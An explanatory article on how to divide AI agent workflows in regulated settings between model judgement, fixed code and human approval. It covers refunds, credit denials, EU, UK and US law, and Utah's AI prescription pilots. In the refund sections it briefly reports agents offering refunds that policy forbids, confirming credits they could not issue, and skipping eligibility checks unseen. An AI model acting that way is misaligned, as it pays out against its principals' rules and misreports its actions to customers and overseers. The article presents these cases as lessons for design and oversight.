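# Graded autonomy for AI agents: which steps to leave to the model and which to fix in regulated workflows

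## How one refund request divides into judged and fixed steps

Graded autonomy is an approach to building AI agents in which an organisation decides, for each step, how much to leave to a language model and how much to fix in advance. It matters most where the organisation must follow rules and answer for the result, such as when it pays refunds, gives customers legally required notices, or decides who is eligible for a benefit. Such work involves understanding what a customer wrote and applying rules to dates or sums. Language models are good at understanding the customer, but a few lines of ordinary code are better for the calculations because they give the same answer every time.

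A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces more text. Weber (2026) writes in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* that it "cannot act". The surrounding software therefore offers the model tools, such as a function that looks up an order. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of text with the tool's name and the values to pass to it. The software runs the function and returns the result to the model. An agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps in this way.

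Some tool calls only read data, while write actions change something outside the conversation, for example by paying money, canceling an order or sending an email. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, distinguishes the range of actions an agent can take from its autonomy, meaning how freely it decides what to do. For example, an agent with no payment tool cannot pay a wrong refund, however autonomous it is.

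### The kettle

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop to say that their kettle trips the fuse whenever it is on. They bought it from the shop 24 days ago with a $10 discount off the $80 list price. The shop has a 30-day return window.

The shop can give each step one of three grades of autonomy. In open-ended reasoning, the model chooses what to do next and when to stop. In a guided step, the shop sets the path and the permitted answers, and the model judges within them. A fixed step runs as code or a decision table, so the same input always gives the same output. To choose a grade, the shop can first ask whether the step has one correct outcome once people agree on the facts, though how serious a mistake would be and other criteria also matter.

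| Step | One correct outcome once people agree on the facts? | Grade that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Read the message | No | Open-ended |
| Verify identity | Yes: the details match the account or they don't | Fixed |
| Fetch the order | Yes | Fixed |
| Classify the reason | Often not | Guided |
| Check the window | Yes: 24 days is within 30 | Fixed |
| Compute the amount | Yes: $80 − $10 = $70 | Fixed |
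| Pay | Yes: $70, once, by a permitted method | Fixed, behind a gate |
| Send the reply | Not for the wording; yes for the figures and any required notice | Guided |

The first step is reading the customer's message, which a rigid form handles worst. The customer may want a refund, a replacement or just advice, and may mention a scorched socket that no drop-down menu covers. The model can notice that, or ask a question if the message is unclear.

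Identity and order lookup is a comparison of values, although the agent may have to ask the customer for a postcode first. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a set of test cases for business agents, includes a support task in which two customer accounts look alike and the agent must act on the right one. If the lookup uses a unique customer number, the model doesn't have to guess which account is right.

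Classifying the reason is harder. "Trips the fuse" suggests a defect, but an overloaded circuit would produce the same complaint, and two experienced clerks might classify it differently. So the model makes the judgment, but it has to choose from a short list (defective, damaged in delivery, changed mind, unclear) because the later code can only branch on values its programmers anticipated.

Checking the refund window and calculating the amount can be fixed steps only after the shop has filled the gaps in its written policy, such as whether the 30 days run from purchase or delivery and whether the customer gets the postage back. A programmer writing the rule has to ask someone how to fill these gaps. If a model handles these steps instead, it can decide differently in each case, and nobody may notice that the policy doesn't cover the question.

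Payment is the write action, so it sits behind a gate, a check that must pass before the action may run. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a simulated retail case in which a customer wanted to return a $989.70 tablet and get the refund on a Mastercard. The customer had paid with a gift card, and the policy allowed a refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the customer's profile. The agent offered the Mastercard refund even though it had read the order, including the payment method. The gate blocked the proposed refund and returned the reason to the model. The agent's error is a good argument for putting the check outside the model.

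The reply needs tact, so the model is useful here, but it can also promise things the shop can't deliver. In another case from the *Era by Eon* benchmark, a user asks the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, but none of the agent's tools can issue one, so a reply that confirms the credit is wrong. For the kettle refund, the shop can let the model write the apology while code inserts the $70 and the exact text of any notice.

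### The same request, run three ways

If every step is left open-ended, the model receives the message, the written policy and all the tools. It works in a reason-and-act loop, in which it reasons about the next move, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats until it judges the task complete. On a good run it does all eight steps and refunds $70. On another run it might take the price from the product page and refund $80. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) illustrates this variation with a similar support agent. For the same customer message, one run asks a clarifying question, another checks the account first, and another recommends passing the case to a human.

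The payment system may not catch a skipped step. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a refund desk with seven tools and a written procedure much like the one above. Mohammadi built its refund tool to pay out even if the agent never checked eligibility, arguing that a real payment interface would do the same.

In a guided run, a program sets the order of the steps. It calls the model to read the message, calls it again to identify the reason for the request, and starts the payment step only after the earlier steps have finished. This guarantees that the window check runs. But if the shop leaves that check to the model, the model can still get it wrong, for example by concluding that 24 days is not fewer than 30.

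The remaining design turns the rule steps into code as well. The core of it is short:

```
if identity_ok and days_since_purchase <= 30 and not already_refunded:
    refund = list_price - discount    # 80 - 10 = 70
```

The model now only reads, classifies and drafts. For a confirmed defect, the refund is $70 on every run. The refund can still vary, because the code depends on the model's classification. Suppose the shop charges a 15% restocking fee when a customer has changed their mind. If the model wrongly files the kettle under "changed mind", the code will correctly apply the fee and compute $59.50 every time.

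*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general case for moving control into code. It separates steps that must run exactly as specified, such as loops and branches, from steps that call for judgement under uncertainty, such as summarising text. A model that picks the next step samples from a distribution, so a fully correct run becomes less likely as the run gets longer. If each of eight steps goes right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, about 92% of cases will have no errors. A better model raises that figure but does not bring it to 100%. Qi and colleagues accept that a model-run loop may suit exploratory work with no known structure, but this exception has little bearing on refunds, whose structure is known.

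Few organisations choose one grade of autonomy for everything. IMDA describes most enterprise agents as hybrids of deterministic rules and some autonomy. Some vendors now sell notations for writing these hybrids, such as Salesforce's Agent Script.

### Why a model can answer the same input differently

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

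$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The software then usually draws a token at random with those probabilities. The temperature, $T$, controls how widely the draws spread. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example with four candidate tokens, the best-scoring token has a probability of 0.637 at a temperature of 1, so more than a third of draws produce a different token. At a temperature of 0.5, the best-scoring token's probability rises to 0.869.

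A different token often changes only the wording of a chat reply, but it can make an agent call the escalation tool instead of looking up the order, and everything after that point then differs too.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the software take the top-scoring token every time. That removes the random draw, but the scores can still shift slightly. A server processes many customers' requests together in batches, and the make-up of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round at each step, a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one scores higher. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes this effect, in which the same prompt at temperature zero can produce different text when it runs in a batch than when it runs alone.

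The outcome of a refund request can also change between two runs because someone edited the policy text or the order database changed. This affects code too, but a shop that has kept the inputs can rerun its code and expect the same answer. Hydari and Iqbal show that rerunning a model exactly requires the same model, context, random draws and numerical conditions, and a customer of a hosted service seldom controls all of these.

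### Who decides, and who approves

People often use "autonomy" for two separate matters: how much the model decides compared with code, and how much a person has to approve. The grades above concern the split between model and code. For the human side, Feng and colleagues offer a scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they name five levels after the user's role. Their "user" is whoever makes the initial request. At a refund desk the person with the power to approve is normally an employee and not the customer, so the kettle version puts the employee in that role:

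1. Operator. The employee runs the case and calls on the agent for help, perhaps to summarise the message.
2. Collaborator. Employee and agent share the planning and the work, and the employee can take over any part at any time.
3. Consultant. The agent runs the case and asks for the employee's view, for instance on whether a tripped fuse counts as a defect.
4. Approver. The agent involves the employee only when it is stuck or needs sign-off on a consequential action such as the $70 payment.
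5. Observer. The employee can watch the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

The two scales are independent. A refund script with no language model can run without human approval, while an agent that reasons freely about every step can still need a person's approval before each action. Adding an approver therefore does not make the agent's proposals more consistent, and a workflow whose rules have been moved into code does not gain human oversight as a result.

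An employee can also sign off on a refund without checking it. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can keep approvers from "meaningless rubber stamping" at the fourth level. An employee who sees only "Refund $80 to customer?" and a green button is unlikely to notice the missing discount.

### Accountability, predictability and auditability

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. For the kettle refund, someone must explain the decision to the customer or a regulator and bear the consequences if it was wrong, and that cannot sensibly be the model. IMDA places responsibility on the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them, whichever grade of autonomy they chose for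 each step.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites a definition from the standards bodies ISO and IEC, in which predictability lets stakeholders make reliable assumptions about the outcome. The test is whether someone who knows the policy and the agreed facts can say beforehand what the customer will get. Ordinary users seem to expect something like this. When *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) asked people what it means to be able to predict an AI system, one answered that a given input "should always produce the same output".

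Usage of these terms varies. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls sameness across repeated runs "consistency" and uses "predictability" to mean whether a system can recognise when it is likely to fail. Neither property implies correctness, since an agent that wrongly refunds $80 on every discounted kettle is still consistent.

A workflow is auditable if an outsider could establish months later, from the records alone, which steps ran, on what inputs, and whether they followed the policy. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) breaks this into five questions: which actions the agent took, under what circumstances, whether they followed the policy, who answers for them, and whether anyone could have altered the records. The paper also proves that if the records omit a field that a rule depends on, nobody can decide from them whether the agent obeyed the rule,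 however many other events they contain. For example, if the records omit the kettle's purchase date, nobody can tell from them whether the agent applied the 30-day check correctly.

Nian and colleagues also claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This follows from their own definition of accountability as the ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility. The claim is too strong on Bovens's definition, because a court can order a shop to pay even if the shop kept no logs, although the shop would then be unable to explain its actions.

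The customer's copy of the conversation can't be relied on to show whether the agent skipped a step. Mohammadi planted faults in correct refund runs, for example by removing the eligibility check, and asked a language model to judge the results. Four of the six fault types left the final reply unchanged. When the model saw only the request and the reply, it flagged those faulty runs no more often than the correct runs they came from. When it had the full record and an instruction to check each step, it caught all 200 of those faults and raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs. It was much worse at spotting promises the agent had invented in the reply. It caught one of four such sentences every time, but the other three only once in 42 attempts. These were planted faults on a simulated refund desk, so the rates may not carry over to a real one. The difficulty of detecting skipped steps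 from the conversation alone will carry over, because a $70 refund paid without an eligibility check can produce the same email as one paid properly.

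## What the law asks of refund, disclosure and eligibility decisions

Customers rarely ask how a shop decided to grant a $70 refund, but people do ask for reasons when they are refused. A person refused a loan in the EU can demand an explanation of the procedure behind the decision, and a US lender must give specific reasons for a refusal. A shop has fewer duties to explain its decisions, but it must decide refunds correctly and give customers accurate information about them. Bank supervisors look beyond individual decisions and ask for records of the whole system.

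Most of these rules are older than language-model agents, and few mention autonomy. They still affect which steps an organisation can safely leave to a model, because the organisation may later have to account for any step.

### Eligibility in the EU and the UK

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing them a loan. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must also let the person obtain human review, give their view and contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the wording of the contract exception.

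Article 22 applies regardless of the technology used. It covers a points table that a bank's staff wrote by hand as well as a language model, so a lender that moves an eligibility step from the model into code keeps the same duties. A decision falls outside the article if a human really weighs the case.

In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) applied Article 22 to a credit score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score for a loan applicant, and the bank rejected the applicant. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from either firm, because the agency would owe none if it had made no decision, and the bank didn't know how the agency had arrived at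 the score.

That reasoning matters to anyone who divides a case into steps. Suppose a lender has a language model rate each applicant's job as stable or unstable, and a line of code then refuses everyone with an unstable rating. The code is transparent, but the rating decides the outcome. After *SCHUFA*, the lender would struggle to argue that the rating was merely an input. It would struggle just as much if it replaced the code with an employee who always follows the rating.

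In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the CJEU set out what a person can ask for after an automated credit check leads to a refusal. A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after such a check, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Most important for agents, the person can ask for "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. A general description of how the company scores people would not meet that standard if this customer's case was handled differently.

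The Court also said that a complex formula isn't a sufficient explanation, because few people could use it. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. With a fixed rule, the lender can easily change the income figure, run the code again and report the income at which the decision changes. If a model makes the judgment, the lender would have to rerun it on altered inputs, probably many times, and might find only that refusals become less frequent as income rises, which would be true but not much help to someone deciding whether to appeal.

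A company that claims trade secrecy must still give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's.

The EU AI Act adds duties concerning the system itself. Annex III classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide on essential benefits and services, or if it assesses people's creditworthiness for purposes other than detecting fraud. Organisations that use such a system must keep its logs for at least six months and have people with the necessary competence and authority oversee it. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates that law to 27 July, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new start date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital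 Omnibus on AI has been published* lists access to essential services among the postponed fields. A lender or benefits office in the EU therefore has about another year before these duties apply, but its GDPR duties apply now.

Under the AI Act, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the choice between model and code can change which duties apply. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its recitals exclude systems that only execute rules people wrote. A benefits rule written by officials therefore falls outside the Act but stays within the GDPR. A credit formula that runs as a fixed procedure may still count as AI if a computer learned its weights from past loans. The Act also exempts some AI that performs only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents, provided it doesn't profile people. A lender could plausibly use that exemption for a model that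 files payslips, but not for one that rates the applicant.

The UK loosened its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026, when replacement provisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions without meeting one of the three old exceptions. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. Organisations must still tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention when they ask. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it lacked "meaningful human involvement", so a decision that an employee approves without seeing the file would probably still count as solely automated.

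### The reasons in a US denial letter

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a US lender normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it denies credit, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them. These rules apply whether an employee, a scoring formula or a language model made the decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed changes to Regulation B in November 2025, but they concerned discrimination claims and special lending programmes, not the content of this notice.

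Suppose Dana Ruiz applies for a $12,000 car loan. She earns $3,200 a month in wages and about $900 from freelance work, and pays $1,500 a month on existing debts. The lender's agent handles the application like this:

1. A language model reads her payslips and bank statements and records her monthly income.
2. Code takes her debt payments from a credit report, divides them by that income, and refuses the loan if the result is above 40%.
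3. A scoring formula assesses applicants who pass.
4. The agent sends a letter.

The model leaves out the freelance income because Ruiz supplied no contract for it. The code computes $1,500 ÷ $3,200, or 47%, and refuses the application. If the model had included the freelance income, the ratio would have been 37% and Ruiz would have gone on to scoring.

Most of the letter can be fixed text:

| Part of the notice | What determines it | Fixed text? |
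|---|---|---|
| Statement that the lender denied the loan | The outcome | Yes, once code knows the outcome |
| Lender's name and address | The lender | Yes |
| Notice that federal law bars discrimination in lending, with the responsible agency's name | Regulation B supplies wording to follow | Yes |
| Credit bureau's details, and the rights to a free report and to dispute errors | The Fair Credit Reporting Act, because the lender used a report | Yes, with the bureau's details filled in |
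| Credit score and the factors that hurt it | Whether the lender used a score | No: Ruiz's case never reached scoring, so the letter omits this part |
| Principal reasons for the denial | The steps that led to the refusal | Only the wording of each possible reason |

The last row is the hard case. Regulation B's sample form includes "excessive obligations in relation to income", which accurately describes the 47%. But Ruiz failed because of an earlier judgement about which income to count, which the form covers separately as "unable to verify income". If the letter gave only the first reason, Ruiz wouldn't know that a freelance contract might help her qualify. A careful lender would give both reasons, but it can do so only if the model's step recorded that it had excluded $900, and why.

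Under Regulation B and its official commentary, a lender explaining a refusal can't say only that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or missed the qualifying score. It can't tick the nearest reason on the sample form if it used a different factor. If a fact such as a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact. If a lender combines a scoring formula with human judgement, the commentary requires the reasons to come from the part that the applicant failed. That provision is much older than language-model agents but fits them well, so a lender that mixes model-judged steps with code has to know which step led to the refusal.

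Having a language model write the reasons after the decision is therefore risky. Given Ruiz's file and the word "denied", a model could write a fluent paragraph about her short credit history even if no step considered it. It is safer for each step to output a reason code whenever it refuses or excludes something, and for ordinary software to look up the approved sentence for that code. The model can still write the polite opening.

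Lenders must also keep the application, the recorded information they used to evaluate it and the notice for 25 months after notifying a consumer. Ruiz's payslips alone wouldn't show the income figure the model produced, so the lender should treat that figure as part of the recorded information. It can't count on recreating the figure later. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) describes a routine model refresh that moved an applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross a threshold, so the new model could not reproduce the old denial.

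### Refund rights and what the agent tells customers

A shop must pay the refunds it owes and tell customers the truth about their rights, but refusing a refund rarely obliges it to explain an algorithm. The most direct guidance on using agents for refunds comes from the UK's consumer law enforcer, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Under the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for its agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The statutes behind the guidance are legally binding, although the guidance itself is not, according to the law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*.

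The CMA uses refunds as one of its worked examples. It says businesses should design the agent around both statutory rights and their own contract terms, and have someone with appropriate experience regularly review its exchanges with customers. The reviewer should check whether decisions reflect the nature of each request and any differences in time limits or amounts due. If, for example, the agent does not always take the shop's extended returns policy into account, the CMA tells the business to refine the relevant prompts and workflows quickly.

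It leaves open which of the two to change. For a returns window, the workflow looks like the better choice, because a date comparison in code will apply the policy every time, while a new prompt may lead the agent to apply it more often.

The CMA is less clear about how closely people must supervise the agent. Its general advice is to have a human in the loop who actively checks that the agent is making correct decisions, which could mean approving every refund. In its refund example, however, the CMA asks only for regular review, which a weekly sample might satisfy. A shop that pays thousands of small refunds will prefer sampling, and the example gives some support for that.

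UK law also makes it more important to classify the kettle from the earlier example correctly. Suppose the shop sold it online to a UK consumer who wants to return it after 24 days. If the kettle was faulty, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 gives the customer 30 days to reject it for a full refund. The shop must pay within 14 days of agreeing that it owes the refund, may not charge a fee, and must use the original means of payment unless the customer expressly agrees to another. If the customer changed their mind, the statutory period for cancelling an online purchase is normally 14 days from delivery, so on day 24 they can rely only on the shop's own returns policy.

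The label the model picks therefore determines whether the refund is handled as a legal right or under the shop's own terms. If the model labels the return of a faulty kettle "changed mind" and the code deducts the 15% restocking fee, the shop withholds $10.50 that it legally owes the customer.

Fixed code can break the law too. The earlier code paid a refund only within 30 days of purchase. That rule works for customers who change their minds, but a customer whose kettle fails on day 31 can still claim a repair or replacement, and a further remedy if that doesn't work. During the first six months, the law generally presumes that the fault was there at delivery. Code that refuses everyone after day 30 would be consistent and easy to audit, but it would wrongly reject all of these claims. Australia's Robodebt scheme had this kind of flaw on a national scale, using a fixed formula to raise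 unlawful debts against benefit recipients.

A business can also be liable for what its agent says about a refund. The CMA expects agents to answer questions about prices, products and rights accurately, and not to mislead people by leaving things out. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a refund. A shop can reduce this risk by letting the model choose which approved statement of rights applies and having code insert it word for word.

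Telling customers that they are dealing with AI is simpler still. The CMA advises businesses to say so if it might affect people's decisions. Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that users know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. A standard line at the start of the conversation can tell them this, so the model doesn't have to decide whether to.

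### Bank supervisors and Singapore's framework

On 17 April 2026 the US banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method, such as a formula that estimates whether a borrower will default, and model risk as the potential for financial harm from relying on one. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes good practice as keeping an inventory of models, documenting them adequately, and making clear who is responsible for each stage from development to monitoring. It also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts with enough independence and standing to bring about change.

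Little of this guidance applies to an agent workflow. Its definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and most deterministic, rule-based software, and a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". In a bank agent for disputed card payments, for example, a language model might read the complaint, a statistical formula might estimate the chance of fraud, and code might apply the refund limits. Only the fraud formula would fall within the guidance. For everything else, the agencies tell banks to rely on their own risk management and governance.

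The guidance isn't enforceable either. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), tells banks that they will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of law or to unsafe banking. The 2026 text is weaker than Han's description of model-risk guidance, under which a lender must be able to show how it produced a decision. Regulation B gives a refused borrower much more than the guidance does. The gap for agents may be temporary, since the OCC announced in April that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

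Canada's approach is broader but is not yet in effect. Friesen (2026), in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, reported in July that banks and insurers had less than a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions. The federal Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions' Guideline E-23 on model risk, which explicitly covers AI and machine learning, applies from 1 May 2027. Institutions must rate each model's risk and can consider its autonomy when doing so. A bank that moves a step from open-ended reasoning into a guided workflow may therefore be able to justify a lower rating and lighter review.

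Singapore's January 2026 framework from IMDA is voluntary, but it is the only one of the three written specifically for agents. It advises organisations to give an agent only the tools and permissions its task requires. For process-driven work, it suggests having the agent follow a set operating procedure, which amounts to a guided workflow.

| | Records | Named responsibility | Limits on the agent |
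|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance (not enforceable; excludes agents) | Model inventory and documentation | Clear roles from development to monitoring | None specific to agents |
| Canada's E-23 (from 1 May 2027) | Inventory that includes approved uses and known limitations | An owner, developer, reviewer and approver for models | Controls in proportion to the risk rating |
| Singapore's framework (voluntary) | Logs that let people trace an agent's actions | An identity for each agent, linked to a responsible person or team | Minimal tools and permissions, set procedures, and human approval at important points |

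A bank could satisfy the first two columns with good paperwork, even if its agent were free to do almost anything. The third column affects how the bank's engineers build the agent, and only Singapore's entry there has much detail.

### Utah's acne prescriptions: a grade agreed with a regulator

Under all these rules, the organisation mostly chooses the grade of autonomy for each step and is responsible for the result. In Utah, however, a regulator agreed the grade in advance for a one-year pilot that Nolla Health, a digital health company, began on 5 October 2026. In the pilot, an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. Patients verify their identity, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

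The system can then pick a treatment only from preapproved pathways, the company said in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). This is a guided step, like choosing "defective" or "changed mind" from the kettle shop's list. The pilot excludes severe acne, and clinicians handle any medicine that isn't topical, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

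Physician review loosens in three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards.
3. After that, a physician reviews only a sample, plus every case that involves a side effect or an escalation.

Accounts of the physician review differ. ABC News, drawing on the company's blog post, describes two physicians reviewing independently in the first stage, at least weekly review in the second, and a 10% monthly sample in the third. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician, daily review, and then a weekly sample.

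The model chooses from a preapproved list in all three stages, so its grade of autonomy stays the same. The stages differ in human approval, the separate scale that Feng and colleagues describe. The physician starts as an approver and moves towards being an observer.

Each time the company loosens the review, it must first reach a patient count, have 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and get written approval from the state, ABC News reports. The first two stages must also last at least four and eight weeks. Those conditions are sensible, but 100 patients are too few to detect rare harm reliably. If the treatment caused a serious reaction in one patient in 100, the chance of seeing none in the first 100 would be about 37%. With 500 patients it would be under 1%. The company chose acne partly because the treatments carry little risk, which makes the small first stage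 easier to defend. The agreement rate may also overstate the system's quality, since a physician might approve a reasonable prescription even if they would have chosen another.

The state's leverage over Nolla comes from a contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), to which the state's licensing division is also a party. Nolla must follow the safety protocol in its own proposal, and changes need written approval signed by all parties. The agreement relaxes certain rules for this service and expressly does not endorse it. It makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring the system and bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm. The office's director told KSL that Nolla also sends the state monthly reports on matters such as patient numbers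 and outcomes.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which another company, Doctronic, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, met more opposition. In its first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with those recommendations 91% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. That is below Nolla's 95% target, although the tasks differ and Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Board members helped develop the Nolla pilot, according to the office's director.

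Utah can waive only its own rules, and its agreement leaves Nolla subject to federal law, so a grade of autonomy that the state has approved could still be unlawful. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises unanswered federal questions, including whether the system is a medical device that needs review by the Food and Drug Administration and whether an AI tool may prescribe at all.

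## How to decide whether a step needs judgement or a fixed rule

The law mostly leaves an organisation free to choose between a model and a fixed procedure for each step. Lawmakers face much the same choice when they write laws. To make roads safer, a legislature can set a speed limit of 50 miles an hour, or it can tell people to drive at a reasonable speed and let the police and courts decide what that means. Legal theorists call the speed limit a rule and the duty to drive reasonably a standard. Their work on when to use each carries over well to agents. The big change is that a language model can now apply a standard for a few cents.

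### Rules cost more to write, standards cost more to apply

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when someone decides what the law requires. A rule is decided before anyone acts, while a standard leaves a judge or official to decide afterwards, case by case. A rule takes more work to write because its author has to think through the cases in advance. A standard takes more work to apply, both for people trying to figure out what they may do and for the official who later judges what they did. Because a law is written once but applied in every case, the argument for a rule is stronger the more often a question arises.

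A shop that handles 20,000 returns a year should decide in advance how long customers have to return things. It needn't write a rule for a kettle engraved with the wrong name, a case that may come up once in ten years.

Kaplow points out that people also find it easier to act on a rule, because they can find out with little effort what it means for them. A customer can count 30 days, but would have to guess what "a reasonable time" means. The drawback is that a rule catches some cases it shouldn't and misses others. A 30-day return limit turns away a customer who spent the month in hospital and accepts one who used a kettle every day and no longer wants it.

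Kaplow distinguishes when a decision is made from how complex it is. A returns policy with forty exceptions is still a rule if someone wrote the exceptions down beforehand. A policy's complexity is therefore a weak reason for giving a step to a model. The organisation should ask whether its staff could write down the answers in advance.

Kaplow was writing about human officials, whose time is expensive. A model removes most of that expense, but it still makes mistakes, and customers still can't predict its decisions. So for agents, high volume favours rules mostly because more decisions mean more mistakes.

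### Where the discretion goes

When an organisation replaces a judgement with a fixed procedure, the people who design the procedure take over much of the judging. Bovens and Zouridis (2002) traced this shift in the Netherlands in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*. The officials who awarded student grants once had enormous leeway. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. If the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he might decide the student didn't need a grant.

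By the early 1980s, computers proposed the decisions and officials did little more than accept or reject them. After a new law in 1986, a person looked at an application only if the student objected. Officials could no longer penalise a student for owning a car. But designers had to choose definitions and make vague terms precise, and each choice applied to every student. An administrative court later rejected how they had translated the rules on travel expenses.

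The new system could also be too rigid. Before 1990, a Dutch prosecutor could reduce a speeding fine if the driver showed convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing. The law no longer allowed this under the automated system that followed. Bovens and Zouridis propose hardship clauses, which let people raise circumstances that the program doesn't cover, and a guarantee that a member of staff will review a case on request. They also want agencies to publish their decision trees, since choosing what a vague term means is close to making law.

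Programmers also change policy without meaning to, as Citron showed in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system. One of them denied Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast and cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. That rule took two years to fix. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions, and staff entered fictitious data to get around its errors. *The Automated Administrative State*, a later article on the same problem, attributes such mistakes to inattention more often than to malice.

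Colorado's system also asked people who applied for food stamps whether they were beggars. Citron could not find out whether a programmer or a policy official came up with the question, because the programmers seem to have left no notes. An organisation that moves a step into code can avoid this by recording who decided what each term means, and why.

Employees in Colorado checked and finalised the system's decisions, but this did not prevent the problems, because people tend to trust a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it, a habit known as automation bias. Bovens and Zouridis cite Groothuis and Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when software supported the whole decision. Most errors arose when it supported only part of the decision, because officials relied on it too heavily. The same risk applies when a case is divided between code,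 a model and a person. If code checks only the return window, the screen should make clear that nobody has yet checked whether the item is faulty.

Having a model apply the written policy doesn't avoid these problems, because the model fills the policy's gaps case by case. Colorado's bad rules were in decision tables, where someone could eventually find and correct them, but a model's equivalent mistake may exist only as a pattern across thousands of cases.

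### Six criteria for a step

Under Citron's test for public agencies, automation suits decisions where consistency matters more than discretion. It doesn't suit decisions where the law says an official "may" do something, where people can plead extenuating circumstances, or where a vague term requires someone to weigh conflicting aims. Bovens and Zouridis similarly found that laws with an if/then structure are easy to automate, unlike laws that only list the interests to consider.

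Together with Kaplow's point about volume and the legal duties to give reasons, this suggests six criteria for a step in an agent's workflow.

| Criterion | Favours a fixed procedure | Favours judgement |
|---|---|---|
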